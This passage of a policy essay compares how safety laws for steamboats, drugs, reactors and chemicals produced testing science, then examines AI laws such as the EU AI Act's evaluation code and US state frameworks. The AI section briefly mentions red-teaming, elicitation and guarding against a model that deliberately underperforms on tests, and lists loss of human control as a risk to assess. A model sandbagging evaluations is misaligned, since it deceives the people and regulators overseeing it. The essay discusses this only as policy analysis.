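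The inspectors also built up some knowledge by investigating accidents, publishing yearly statistics and testing inventions, rejecting inflatable life preservers among others. Under the 1838 law, nobody had been responsible for gathering such knowledge, because an inspector's work ended when he signed the certificate.

Langlois and colleagues suggest that government-funded research may have improved safety more than the rules did, but they did not measure its effect. Few people on the rivers knew of the research at first. The Institute's report had a separate printing of only 500 copies. In 1849 the government issued 10,000 copies of a new study that quoted the report at length, just three years before the law that made much of its advice compulsory.

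### The circle in the chemicals law

Congress began debating a law on toxic chemicals in 1971. Both industry and environmental groups objected, and the law passed only after a series of compromises in 1976, an election year, according to the EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances*. It covered industrial chemicals such as solvents and plastics ingredients, but not drugs, food additives or pesticides, which other laws covered.

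When the EPA began its reviews in 1979, about 62,000 chemicals were already in use, and companies could keep selling them without testing them. According to *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, the EPA could not order a test until it showed either that a chemical might present an "unreasonable risk", or that companies made a lot of it and substantial amounts reached people or the environment. The EPA also had to show that existing data were inadequate and that testing was necessary, and then issue a formal rule.

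Suppose a company made a solvent and nobody had studied whether it caused cancer. The best evidence of a possible risk would be a cancer study, but the EPA needed evidence of a possible risk before it could order one. The EPA could instead try to show that many workers breathed the solvent, but the company knew far more about that than the agency did. The EPA could also argue from a similar chemical that was known to be harmful. But each rule requiring a test could take years, and the company could wait until it was issued.

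By 2005 the EPA had ordered tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals. GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1990) had found that, almost 14 years after the law passed, the agency had complete test data for only six chemicals and had not finished assessing those. In 1998 the EPA looked for public data on 2,863 chemicals that companies made or imported in amounts over a million pounds a year. It found all six basic kinds of safety information for 7 percent of them and none for 43 percent.

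Companies had little reason to fill the gaps themselves. If a company found that its chemical posed a substantial risk, it had to tell the EPA immediately, but it had no duty to look for such risks.

The rules for new chemicals were only slightly stronger. A company had to notify the EPA 90 days before making one and hand over any test results it had, but it did not have to run tests. The EPA therefore predicted a chemical's dangers from those of tested chemicals with similar molecules. This is the clearest example of the law encouraging a method, though only by leaving the agency short of data. GAO reported that the predictions were useful for screening but not always accurate, especially for general health effects, and that the EPA thought more test data would improve them.

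These reviews led to some action on about 3,500 of 32,000 new chemicals. In roughly 1,600 cases the company withdrew its notice, sometimes after learning that the EPA planned to restrict the chemical or require tests. An EPA official said companies were sometimes unsure that sales would cover the cost of testing. Some of those chemicals may have been harmless and useful, so even this weak law probably kept some good products off the market, as Peltzman argued the drug law did, though on a smaller scale.

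The EPA also tried to get data by agreement. A federal court ruled in 1984 that the agency could not replace formal rules with voluntary deals, so it moved to agreements it believed it could enforce, which covered about 60 chemicals. In 1998 it started a voluntary programme under which companies agreed to supply basic data on most of about 2,800 high-volume chemicals. That was many times more than the EPA had covered by ordering tests, and good evidence that cooperation can produce data without a legal duty. But companies declined to do so for about 300 of the chemicals, and the EPA had no similar programme for those made in smaller amounts.

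The steamboat and chemicals laws failed for different reasons. Boat owners had to produce a certificate before they could run, but the 1838 law did not say what the certificate had to prove. Without that, a stricter duty on owners would have achieved little. Under the 1976 law, the EPA could specify a test whenever it managed to issue a rule, so a longer list of tests would not have helped much. The law needed to put the burden of proof on the companies, which had the chemicals and knew who handled them, just as drug makers had to prove their case.

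It was reasonable for the American approach to start with the chemicals that looked dangerous, because tests cost money and kill laboratory animals, and in 1979 there were not enough laboratories to study all 62,000 chemicals at once. But the EPA needed some basic data on all of them to know which to test first.

### The asbestos decision and the reform of 2016

The EPA had trouble restricting even a chemical with ample data. Asbestos was one of the best-studied causes of cancer, and the agency spent ten years preparing a ban on almost every product that contained it, which it issued in 1989. In October 1991 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit overturned most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*.

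The 1976 law required the EPA to use the "least burdensome" rule that gave adequate protection. The judges found that the agency had compared a ban with doing nothing, without properly examining the options in between. It had also not adequately studied the dangers of substitutes, such as other materials for car brakes. The court calculated that banning asbestos in pipes, shingles and roof coatings would cost $200 million to $300 million and save about seven lives.

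That was a serious objection to those parts of the ban, but it meant that the EPA had to analyse the alternatives product by product, even for a known carcinogen. The EPA also needed "substantial evidence" for its rules to survive in court, whereas the drug law had put that burden on the maker. By 2005 the EPA had restricted only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals under its main power to do so, and its last such rule dated from 1990.

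Congress rewrote the law in June 2016, with support from both parties. The EPA can now order tests when it needs data for a review, without first finding a possible risk. Congress also removed the "least burdensome" requirement and told the agency to ignore costs when deciding whether a risk is unreasonable, though it can still consider them when choosing what to do about the risk. The EPA must now decide on each new chemical before a company can make it, but companies still do not have to submit a standard set of tests. In March 2024 the EPA banned the only type of asbestos that Americans still imported, 35 years after its first attempt.

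The EPA did not get enough staff to use its new powers. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) found that the agency had missed most of its deadlines since 2016, partly because of poor workforce planning. In August 2026 more than 30 scientists and health advocates urged the Senate not to weaken the law, according to SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026).

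Even collecting information that companies already have has been slow. In October 2023 the EPA issued a final reporting rule for PFAS, a large group of long-lasting chemicals used in non-stick and waterproof products (Bergeson 2026, *What Is Happening with EPA’s TSCA Section 8(a)(7) PFAS Reporting Rule?*). Nearly three years later the Senate rejected a Democratic bill to prevent another delay in reporting (Borst 2026, *Senate blocks move to scrap new PFAS reporting deadline*).

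### Europe's rule of no data, no market

The European Union used to have much the same problem. Public authorities had to assess about 100,000 existing chemicals, and from 1993 they chose 141 for priority review. In 2006 the EU replaced this system with REACH, a regulation on the registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals. A company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must now register it and supply safety data, or stop selling it. Larger quantities require more data. Companies that sell the same substance have to share results from animal tests and normally register together.

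REACH gave makers of existing chemicals until 2010, 2013 or 2018 to register them. The earliest deadline applied to chemicals made in the largest quantities and to some of the most dangerous ones. By the last deadline, companies had registered about 21,500 substances. The EU had many of the same chemicals and companies as before REACH, so the change in who had to provide the data is the best explanation for the difference. Comparing the EU before and after REACH gives stronger evidence than comparing it with the United States, where the courts and the chemical industry's politics were also different.

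Much of the data was poor. In 2015 German federal agencies published a review of the files for about 1,800 substances in the highest tonnage group. More than half failed at least one of the requirements they checked. The European Chemicals Agency, which runs the register, reported that about three-quarters of the files it examined closely in 2018 lacked important safety information. The agency picks files that look weak, so the share among all files is probably lower, but the German agencies did not select files that way.

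Companies do not have to run a new test for every question. They can use old studies, argue that a test is unnecessary, or predict a result from a similar substance (read-across). These methods can be sound, and they spare animals, but they also let a company fill in a form without learning much. Before issuing a registration number, the agency checks that the file is complete but does not judge most of the science. A company can usually keep selling while officials ask for better data. In 2019 the agency and the European Commission agreed to check at least 20 percent of files in each tonnage group, up from 5 percent.

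REACH has mostly produced data from established tests, many of them standardised through the OECD. It has also led to some work on methods. Companies had been submitting read-across predictions for years, and so many relied on them that in 2015 the agency published a framework for judging whether a prediction was good enough.

The Commission planned to propose a revision of REACH by the end of 2025. That September, its internal review board rejected the study of the revision's likely effects, and the Commission missed the date.

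## When a legal requirement produces the science it needs

The table compares six laws, including the European chemicals regulation of 2006, on the same four questions. It also gives the time from each law to a usable method.

| Law | What people knew before | What it demanded, and from whom | What followed, and who paid | Would it have come anyway? | Time to a usable method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
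| US steamboats, 1838 | How to test a boiler, from government-funded experiments | An inspector's opinion that the boiler was fit, obtained by the owner | Almost nothing until a second law ordered pressure tests | The method existed, but few people on the rivers knew of it | 14 years (1852) |
| US reactors, 1954 | Very little about large accidents | "Adequate protection" from companies, as judged by the AEC | Cooling experiments, the 1974 rule and the 1975 risk study, mostly with public money | Partly, since other countries had the same problems | About 20 years (1974–1975) |
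| US drugs, 1962 | How to run a randomised trial | Well-controlled studies from companies before sale | A written standard, and trials that companies paid for | The method, yes; a trial of almost every new drug, probably not | 8 years (1970) |
| US cars, 1966 | A good deal about injuries, but dummies varied | Cars that passed objective tests, from makers | A consistent dummy, developed by General Motors | Probably, but later | 7 years (1973) |
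| US chemicals, 1976 | Standard toxicity tests | Proof from the EPA that a test was needed | Tests ordered for fewer than 200 of 62,000 chemicals by 2005 | Most of it did not come | 40 years until the EPA could order tests without first showing a risk (2016) |
| EU chemicals, 2006 | The same tests | Data from companies before they could sell | Files on about 21,500 substances, many of them poor, at companies' expense | Unlikely, since the old system had moved slowly | 4 to 12 years for the data (2010–2018) |

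The lags had different causes. Specialists had the randomised trial 14 years before the drug law, and the FDA spent the eight years after the law writing the method down and defending it. Carmakers already had crash-test dummies but needed consistent ones. Reactor engineers had to develop much of their method from scratch. For steamboats and American chemicals, most of the lag came before Congress changed the law, so a long lag does not show that the science was immature.

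### Why a company may prefer not to test

Wagner's claim that companies gain by leaving harm unstudied builds on work by Mary Lyndon, a law professor who asked why makers of toxic products did so little research on long-term safety. Tests cost money, and customers rarely reward a company for testing because they cannot check its claims. A bad result also hurts the company more than a good one helps it. If rats fed a chemical do not get cancer, the study rules out only one harm, in one species, at the doses tested. Cancer in the rats would immediately damage the chemical's reputation and give people who think it injured them evidence to use in court.

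Companies have even less reason to pay for a better test method, because their competitors can use it for free. The EPA spent more than 13 years trying to require tests for nerve damage, and most of the criticism came from the chemical industry. The rule the agency finished in 1993 covered ten chemicals and only some of the effects it was worried about.

Some of the missing research was not hard to do. In 1980, after a wave of toxic shock syndrome cases, the US Centers for Disease Control asked tampon makers for safety research and got almost none. The agency's own second study found the cause in three to four weeks, a bacterium that thrived in a small percentage of women when they used tampons. Johnson & Johnson had received 150 of the more serious complaints since 1975, but had still not studied whether tampons were linked to infection when a case against it came to trial.

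Some invented figures show why a company might choose not to know. Suppose a solvent will earn its maker $50 million. A cancer study costs $2 million and has a one in five chance of finding harm, which would cost the company $30 million in lost sales and lawsuits. A clean result would bring in an extra $1 million. On average, testing changes the company's profit, in millions of dollars, by:

−2 + (0.2 × −30) + (0.8 × 1) = −7.2

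The company would therefore rather not test unless it expects someone else to find the harm. In that case, liability can give it a reason to test, as Ball would hope. Research on breast implants and on Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, peaked after juries found against the makers. The later studies suggested that Bendectin caused birth defects extremely rarely, if ever. But the research on both products came after women had been using them for years.

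### Making silence expensive

Now suppose the law bans the solvent until its maker has a clean result. A company that does not test earns nothing, and one that does can expect, in millions of dollars:

−2 + (0.8 × 50) = 38

The study and its odds are the same, but the company now wants to run it. The ban also keeps some harmless products from customers. If a harmless solvent would earn only $2 million, the company won't test it, because the study costs $2 million and the expected return is $1.6 million. Peltzman made much the same complaint about drugs. And a company that has to pass a test will look for an easy one. If officials accept a $100,000 review of old studies that always comes out clean, the company makes $49.9 million without anyone learning whether its product is safe.

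Premarket approval is an extreme example of what lawyers call a penalty default. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner introduced the term in 1989 for contract terms that apply unless the parties agree otherwise, and that are unwelcome enough to make the better-informed party disclose what it knows. *Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation* (Karkkainen 2006) applies the idea to harsh rules that a company can escape by offering something at least as good for the environment, which requires it to investigate and disclose what it finds. Karkkainen counts the 1970 environmental law that helped bring about the Reactor Safety Study as an accidental example.

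A harsh rule can prompt research without being a ban. When the EPA lacks better evidence about a chemical that causes cancer, it usually assumes that even the smallest dose does some harm. Only research can show otherwise, so chemical companies have paid for a good deal of research on how cancers start. In 2000 a federal appeals court struck down the agency's drinking-water goal of zero for chloroform, a by-product of chlorination, because the best evidence pointed to a safe dose. The 1974 reactor rule gave companies a similar motive, but in both cases they had reason to fund only research that might help get the rule relaxed.

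California's Proposition 65 requires businesses to warn people about chemicals that cause cancer. In *Toxic Chemical Control Policy* (2002), the law's principal author, the environmental lawyer David Roe, argued that it led California companies to cut their use and release of these chemicals much more than companies elsewhere did. He contrasted this with large failures of federal policy. Roe was defending his own law, and lower pollution is only indirect evidence of better testing.

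A ban changes the incentive only for products that still need permission. Wagner cites a 1984 review that found no toxicity information for 38 percent of pesticides and complete testing for only 10 percent, with the worst gaps among pesticides already in use before the rules became strict. Congress avoided this problem with drugs by making companies prove that their old products worked too.

Drug companies also behave differently before and after approval. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who studies the FDA, said in Microsoft's 2025 podcast series *AI Testing and Evaluation* that there would be fewer randomised trials, and probably weaker evidence, if the agency could not keep drugs off the market. In the final episode, Microsoft's Amanda Craig Deckard reported that companies do not always carry out the studies required of them after approval. The experts she had consulted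 blamed the focus on market entry and regulators' limited resources. Because the same companies know how to run both kinds of study, the difference is good evidence that access to the market matters.

### Five conditions

Five conditions might explain why some laws led to assessment science and others did not. The table splits the reactor case into three because the AEC's approach to emergency cooling changed in 1971 and its study of accident odds had a different origin.

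| Case | Did the science come? | Maker had the burden of proof | Sale or use depended on the result | A partial method existed | An outside body could reject weak evidence | Regulator had research money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, 1962 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little of its own |
| Cars, 1966 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Some |
| Reactor cooling before 1971 | Slowly | Yes | On paper | Barely | It could only advise | Yes, then cuts |
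| Reactor cooling from 1971 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly, through hearings | Yes |
| Reactor accident odds, 1972 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Steamboats, 1838 | No | Yes | On paper | Yes | No | Only before the law |
| Steamboats, 1852 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Salaried inspectors could | Little |
| US chemicals, 1976 | Very little | No | No | Yes | Yes, but it rejected the EPA's | Some |
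| EU chemicals, 2006 | Data of uneven quality | Yes | On filing | Yes | Seldom | Little |

Both of the disappointing cases had a partial method, so having one does not distinguish the successes from the failures. A partial method does seem to save time, since the drug and car laws led to a usable method in less than half the time the reactor law took.

The AEC had a large safety research budget in the mid-1960s and still had no adequate test of emergency cooling, so research money does not distinguish the cases either. But testing emergency cooling did need public money, because no company was likely to build a reactor to break its pipes, whereas Upjohn could pay for a trial in 50 patients itself.

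Putting the burden of proof on companies and making market access depend on meeting it mostly affected how much data they produced, as the American and European chemicals laws show. The American law of 1976 said manufacturers should be responsible for developing safety data, but made the EPA justify each test. The voluntary American programme of 1998 is an important exception, because companies agreed to provide basic data on most of the chemicals it covered. Neither condition guaranteed good evidence, since an inspector's signature satisfied the steamboat law and engineering judgement often satisfied the AEC.

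The clearest difference between the successes and the failures is whether someone independent could reject weak evidence. The Academy's panels and the courts rejected weak evidence about drugs. The AEC could overrule its safeguards committee, and research on emergency cooling recovered only when the press, licensing boards and a public hearing exposed the gaps. Steamboat owners in 1838 could choose a more lenient inspector. The European Chemicals Agency seldom judges the science in companies' files.

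Court review can also fail to produce the science a rule needs, as American chemical regulation shows. The court that overturned the asbestos ban rejected the EPA's evidence as too weak, and because the EPA had the burden of proof, the products stayed on sale. The judges in the *Chrysler* case also rejected the government's work, but one better crash-test dummy could serve for every car, whereas the EPA had to build a new case for each chemical, and often for each use.

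The study of accident odds succeeded even though no licence depended on it. This suggests that a regulator under enough pressure from senators, courts and other agencies can develop a method without requiring anything of companies. But the legal duty on companies made a large difference when a method had to be applied to thousands of products.

### Trends, disasters and the choice of cases

The European chemicals law is the best evidence against the claim that the science would have come without a legal requirement. But most of the tests already existed, so the law mainly shows that a requirement can produce data. The comparison between drugs and medical devices is also better evidence of how many trials companies ran than of where the trial method came from.

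In the other cases, the main evidence is the dates. In the car case, they closely link the consistent crash-test dummy to a court ruling, but we can't tell from them when General Motors would have offered the government one without the ruling. It is also hard to separate the effect of the American reactor rule from that of foreign research, and the effect of the pressure test from that of the better inspectors of 1852.

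Another possible explanation is that a disaster leads to both the law and the research. The law then gets credit for research that frightened companies and governments would have paid for anyway. Three Mile Island supports this explanation, because national laboratories began studying human error and fires soon after the accident, years before any licensing rule required risk assessment.

A disaster can lead to research without leading to a law, and a law passed after a disaster may not draw on the research already done. The explosion of the steamboat Helen McGregor in 1830 led to government-funded experiments but no law. The Moselle explosion in 1838 led to a law that made no use of most of those experiments.

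Thalidomide, a safety disaster, led Congress to pass the drug law, but it was the law's requirement to prove efficacy that gave Upjohn a reason to find out whether Panalba worked better than tetracycline alone. Congress passed the reactor law of 1954 to start an industry, not in response to a reactor disaster. Disasters therefore explain the timing of some laws better than they explain which science followed.

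The small number of cases is a harder problem. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, but the table has only nine rows, three of them from the same industry. Anyone filling it in also knows how each case turned out, and may rate the independent reviewer as strong because the science was good. The table can rule out simple claims, such as that a burden on the maker is always enough, but it cannot show that independent review would make the next law work.

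### Eight other fields

Cases that someone else chose are a useful check. In December 2024 Microsoft gathered experts on civil aviation, cybersecurity, financial services, genome editing, medical devices, nanoscience, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals. It published their case studies with its own summary, *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*, and a white paper (2025) with recommendations for policymakers. Microsoft has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells AI. In *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026), it announced agreements for American and British government bodies to help test its most advanced models. It also picked the experts and drew the overall lessons itself.

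The experts agreed that every testing system trades safety against other aims, such as efficiency and innovation, and that early choices are hard to undo. That is an argument for waiting, and the American cases partly support it. Congress took five years to drop the rule on steamboat steering ropes, and the NRC took 14 years to allow realistic cooling calculations. Microsoft noted that strict testing before sale often followed well-documented failures, so disasters influence regulation in other fields too.

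The drug and aviation studies fit the incentive theory well. Benamouzig and Carpenter wrote that the need for approval before a company can earn anything from a new drug "underpins a vast system of global experiment". They also credited scientific innovation, demand for information and political pressure. Paul Alp described aircraft testing as closely tied to the approvals that makers need before anyone can fly their planes.

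Timo Minssen, a law professor who studies medical devices, told Microsoft that high standards can work if the authorities have enough money and staff to enforce them. His view, the FDA's faster reviews in the 1990s and the EPA's missed deadlines after 2016 all suggest that money to review the evidence may matter as much as money to produce it.

In genome editing and nanoscience, experts found it hard to set risk limits before they knew how people would use the technology. Jennifer Dionne lists uses of nanomaterials from drug delivery to food packaging. Microsoft concluded that such technologies need flexible rules suited to each use. Such rules would suit a company that supplies general-purpose models, because its customers would do some of the testing. However, Microsoft says that developers should test the models too.

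Cybersecurity suggests that testing rules don't always produce good tests. Military and intelligence customers began worrying about shared computers in the 1960s, and many experts thought the solution was to set standards and test systems against them. Stewart Baker, a cybersecurity expert, calls the result "at best a partial success" after sixty years. One likely reason is that attackers, unlike the hazards in a crash test, look for whatever the test missed.

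The five conditions leave out a factor that matters in banking, which is whether regulators can contain the damage from a bad result. In a stress test, a regulator estimates whether a bank could survive a deep recession. Kathryn Judge explains that regulators hesitate to run such tests in public without that ability. In early 2009 they could be rigorous because Congress had already provided $700 billion, which the Treasury could use to rescue a bank that failed the test and could not raise money elsewhere. Government support also played a big role in the first test's success, according to a Federal Reserve speech (2025).

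Regulators, like companies, may prefer not to know about safety problems. The AEC had already licensed plants, and it tried to keep the bad results from Idaho quiet. The FDA, by contrast, could take Panalba off the market without threatening the rest of the drug industry.

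## AI laws that require tests without settled methods

The European Union's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. It requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to test them for dangers to the public. That November, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* that no standards existed for such tests and that no other jurisdiction required them. Several American states have since passed AI safety laws of their own. It is too early to know how these laws will turn out, but the four questions asked about the earlier laws already have partial answers.

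### Testing before the law

A *model evaluation* is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, used to judge its risks. Many are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored questions or tasks. In red-teaming, testers attack the model to find ways to make it misbehave. Uplift studies measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous.

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published an evaluation of this last kind in 2023. It compared plans for a biological attack made with a language model's help with plans made using only the internet. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) reports that the model did not make the plans more workable and that much of what it supplied was already online. The design is close to a controlled trial, with the internet-only planners as the comparison group. Nobody can test the attack itself, so the study used a surrogate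 measure, how workable the written plans looked. The result applies only to models of that time, which were much weaker than today's.

Companies were already running evaluations when the Act came into force. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each written a policy that tied safeguards to their results. In 2023, seven companies promised the White House that they would red-team their models. In spring 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and to check whether their models had crossed them. METR, a non-profit evaluator, and Britain's AI Safety Institute had published software for running tests.

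The British institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, had no regulation to enforce. It still recruited experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by paying far more than government usually does, according to a statement by the experts who drafted Europe's detailed safety rules, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Safety regulation therefore had a stronger scientific basis for AI in 2024 than for reactors in 1954, because specialists could test actual products, but a weaker one than for drugs in 1962, because AI specialists had not agreed on what made a test good enough.

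### What Europe requires

Article 55 of the Act requires developers to evaluate their models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", as quoted from the Future of Life Institute's copy of the provision, *Article 55*. They must also try to make the models fail and document the attempts. The duty began in August 2025, but the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, gained its full enforcement role only in August 2026, ComplexDiscovery reported. The office can demand information, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, require safety measures, take a model off the market and impose fines.

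The details are in a voluntary code that independent experts drafted over nine months, with comments from companies and civil society. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out the chapter on safety. Every company that signs it must consider four dangers:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
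- large cyberattacks
- manipulation of people on a large scale

For each danger the company defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. After evaluating the model and allowing a safety margin, the company may release it only if the company decides that the risk is acceptable. Before release it must send the AI Office a report with its reasons, the results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

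The code requires evaluations to have internal validity (the result is true of the test itself), external validity (it holds outside the test) and reproducibility. Together, these requirements are largely similar to the OECD's requirement that a chemical test be reliable and relevant. They are three of the four criteria that Paskov and colleagues had proposed eight months earlier. The code left out the fourth, that other organisations should be able to run the same evaluation easily on their own equipment.

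Companies must also work hard at *elicitation*, getting a model to show everything it can do. They must match the effort a likely criminal would make and guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. The code does not specify how much effort is required, and a small choice can change the result. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' practice with this part of the code. It records weapons-related evaluations that count a task as solved if the model succeeds in any of five attempts.

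Suppose a model has a one in five chance of solving each task, and its attempts are independent. With one attempt per task it scores 20 percent. With five, its expected score is:

1 − 0.8^5 = 0.67, or 67 percent

If the company's danger tier starts at 50 percent, the same model could fall well below it or well above it, depending on how it is tested. Carmakers had the same problem in 1972, when the approved crash-test dummy could have either a stiff neck or a flexible one.

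Signatories must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, a requirement that AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* praises as an answer to longstanding concerns about companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises two exceptions. A company does not need outside evaluators if it cannot find qualified ones after reasonable efforts, or if its model is about as safe as one already shown to be safe.

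The second exception is broad because a model that was on the market before July 2025 can serve as the safe reference, provided the company knows the model well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. In 1962, Congress gave no such exemption to drugs already on the market.

The European AI Office receives the report before the model goes on sale, but the sale does not depend on the office accepting it, so this is not premarket approval. The arrangement is closer to self-certification under the American car law. That law required an objective test, however, while the code lets each developer choose its own tiers and evaluations.

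*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta is not on the list. If the developer of a top model has not signed, it must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

### Standards that arrived late

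The Act also regulates "high-risk" AI systems, such as software used in hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. Lawmakers expected technical standards to supply the details. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards, and the Commission then checks each one against the Act. If the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it get a "presumption of conformity", which means they count as complying unless someone shows otherwise.

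The standards were late partly because a large and varied committee had to reach consensus. Smith writes in a newsletter that another reason was that the EU was asking for standards in areas with "no existing state of the art". Critics also disputed how open the standards bodies were and how varied the committee's experts were, and a complaint to the European Ombudsman followed.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to save time by skipping the final vote on a standard if the earlier consultation went well, and leaving any comments for the next version (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). They called this exceptional and temporary. It cut back the process that gives a standard its authority.

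The first standard, on quality management, followed in July 2026 and became applicable in October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says that the standard "changes everything". It covers how a company organises, documents and controls its work on high-risk systems. It is therefore a *process rule*, which sets how developers must work, document and report, rather than a *substantive rule*, which limits what they may build or sell. An inspector could confirm that a company had followed the standard and still not know whether the company's hiring software treated applicants fairly.

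By then the EU had postponed the main high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2027 and 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, gives the longer delay to AI built into regulated products. It cites the late standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. People who want the science to come before regulation could fairly describe the postponement, two years after the law passed, as the EU following their advice.

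The regulation did not postpone the duty to evaluate general-purpose models, although the first standard does not specify how to evaluate them. The regulation also confirms that codes of practice give no presumption of conformity, so the AI Office may still decide that a developer who follows the code in full has not complied with the law.

### American laws and an unpublished framework

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their own assessment of the risks it poses. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

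The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than the amended version that takes effect in January 2027. *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (Salib, 2025) describes the original bill. Companies that spent at least $100 million on training would have needed "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risks of a disaster that killed more than 100 people or did over $1 billion of damage. The attorney general could have sued for $10 million to $30 million. The amended law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). They must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million.

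Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The federal government has no such statute. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. In October a Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, called the result licensing in practice. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the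 framework.

| Law or framework | Who must produce the evidence | Who can reject it | Does release depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code | The developer, often with outside evaluators | The AI Office | On the developer's own decision; the AI Office can withdraw a model |
| California, SB 53 | The developer | The state can seek fines for breaking the rules | No approval needed |
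| New York, RAISE Act | The developer | The state can seek fines for breaking the rules | No approval needed |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The developer and, from 2028, an independent auditor | The auditor can report failings | No approval needed |
| US federal framework, 2026 | The developer gives access and the government tests | The government | Officially no, but the government has forced a withdrawal |

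The federal framework is the only one in the table under which a government is known to have kept a leading model off the market, and it is the one outsiders know least about. Drug companies in the 1960s could at least read the words "adequate and well-controlled" in the statute. Dean Ball's objection that such rules are arbitrary applies fully if officials can hold back a model without publishing a test.

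### Who could give the words a meaning

The drug law's "well-controlled" referred to a method that specialists already agreed on, but the AI Act's "state of the art" does not. The code defines "state of the art" as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". One advantage is that the requirement rises without anyone amending the law, because if one company publishes a better way to elicit dangerous abilities, the others have to catch up. But the leading developers do much of this research, so they have a large say in what the law requires of them.

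The Act also requires protocols to be both standardised and state of the art, which is difficult because a protocol takes years to standardise and may be outdated by then. Paskov and colleagues warned that rigid standards could do harm in such a new field, and proposed a permanent taskforce of independent researchers to keep the standards up to date.

No body yet has the job of settling how these tests should be done, but several could do it. CEN and CENELEC could write a standard for general-purpose models. The AI Office can issue guidance, and it chairs a group where signatories discuss how to apply the code. The code's drafters recommended reviewing it regularly, perhaps every two years. A fine upheld in court would settle some points for everyone, as the Panalba case did for drug trials. But the 2026 regulation removed the Commission's power to approve a code through a formal legal act,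 and such an act might have been the closest equivalent to the FDA's 1970 rule.

There are fewer ways to settle what the American phrases mean. Courts would have had to work out New York's "appropriate" and "unreasonable" one lawsuit at a time. Salib defends such words on the grounds that broad terms have advantages when nobody yet knows the best precautions. SB 53 leaves most of the content to the framework each developer writes for itself, and a vague framework is hard to violate. Illinois may get clearer standards because auditors need criteria to audit against, and those who work for several companies have a reason to want the same criteria for each.

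### What the laws have produced so far

Laws and executive orders have already led to new testing bodies and documents. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the government's standards institute to write guidance on red-teaming and told the Commerce Department to make developers of high-risk models share their red-teaming results. In November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute set up a taskforce, TRAINS, in which several agencies test models for threats to national security. The Energy Department also worked with the institute on red-teaming at its national laboratories. Ho and colleagues credit the federal mandates with these efforts but doubt that they will last. President Trump revoked the order soon after taking office in 2025. The AI Safety Institute survived as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and evaluations are still central to its work.

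In Europe, the Act led to the quality management standard and to METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model policy, based mainly on the code, for an imaginary developer. Outsiders can also measure companies against the code. The Future of Life Institute's comparisons cover Meta and three Chinese developers, none of which has signed it.

None of these is a test method. A template helps a company write its policy, and a taskforce can run good tests without publishing a procedure that others can repeat. METR and the British institute produced the best-known tools for running evaluations without any legal duty on developers. Companies already knew the AI Act was coming when they wrote their first policies, so some of that work may have anticipated it. The British institute's work is harder to credit to regulation, and looks more like the publicly funded drug trials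 that Britain ran before it had an efficacy law.

Access for outside evaluators has changed more. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) found that most outside assessments relied on public information and products. Evaluators who wanted more access usually needed a special contract with secret terms, and the developer could influence the timing, the scope and what the evaluators published.

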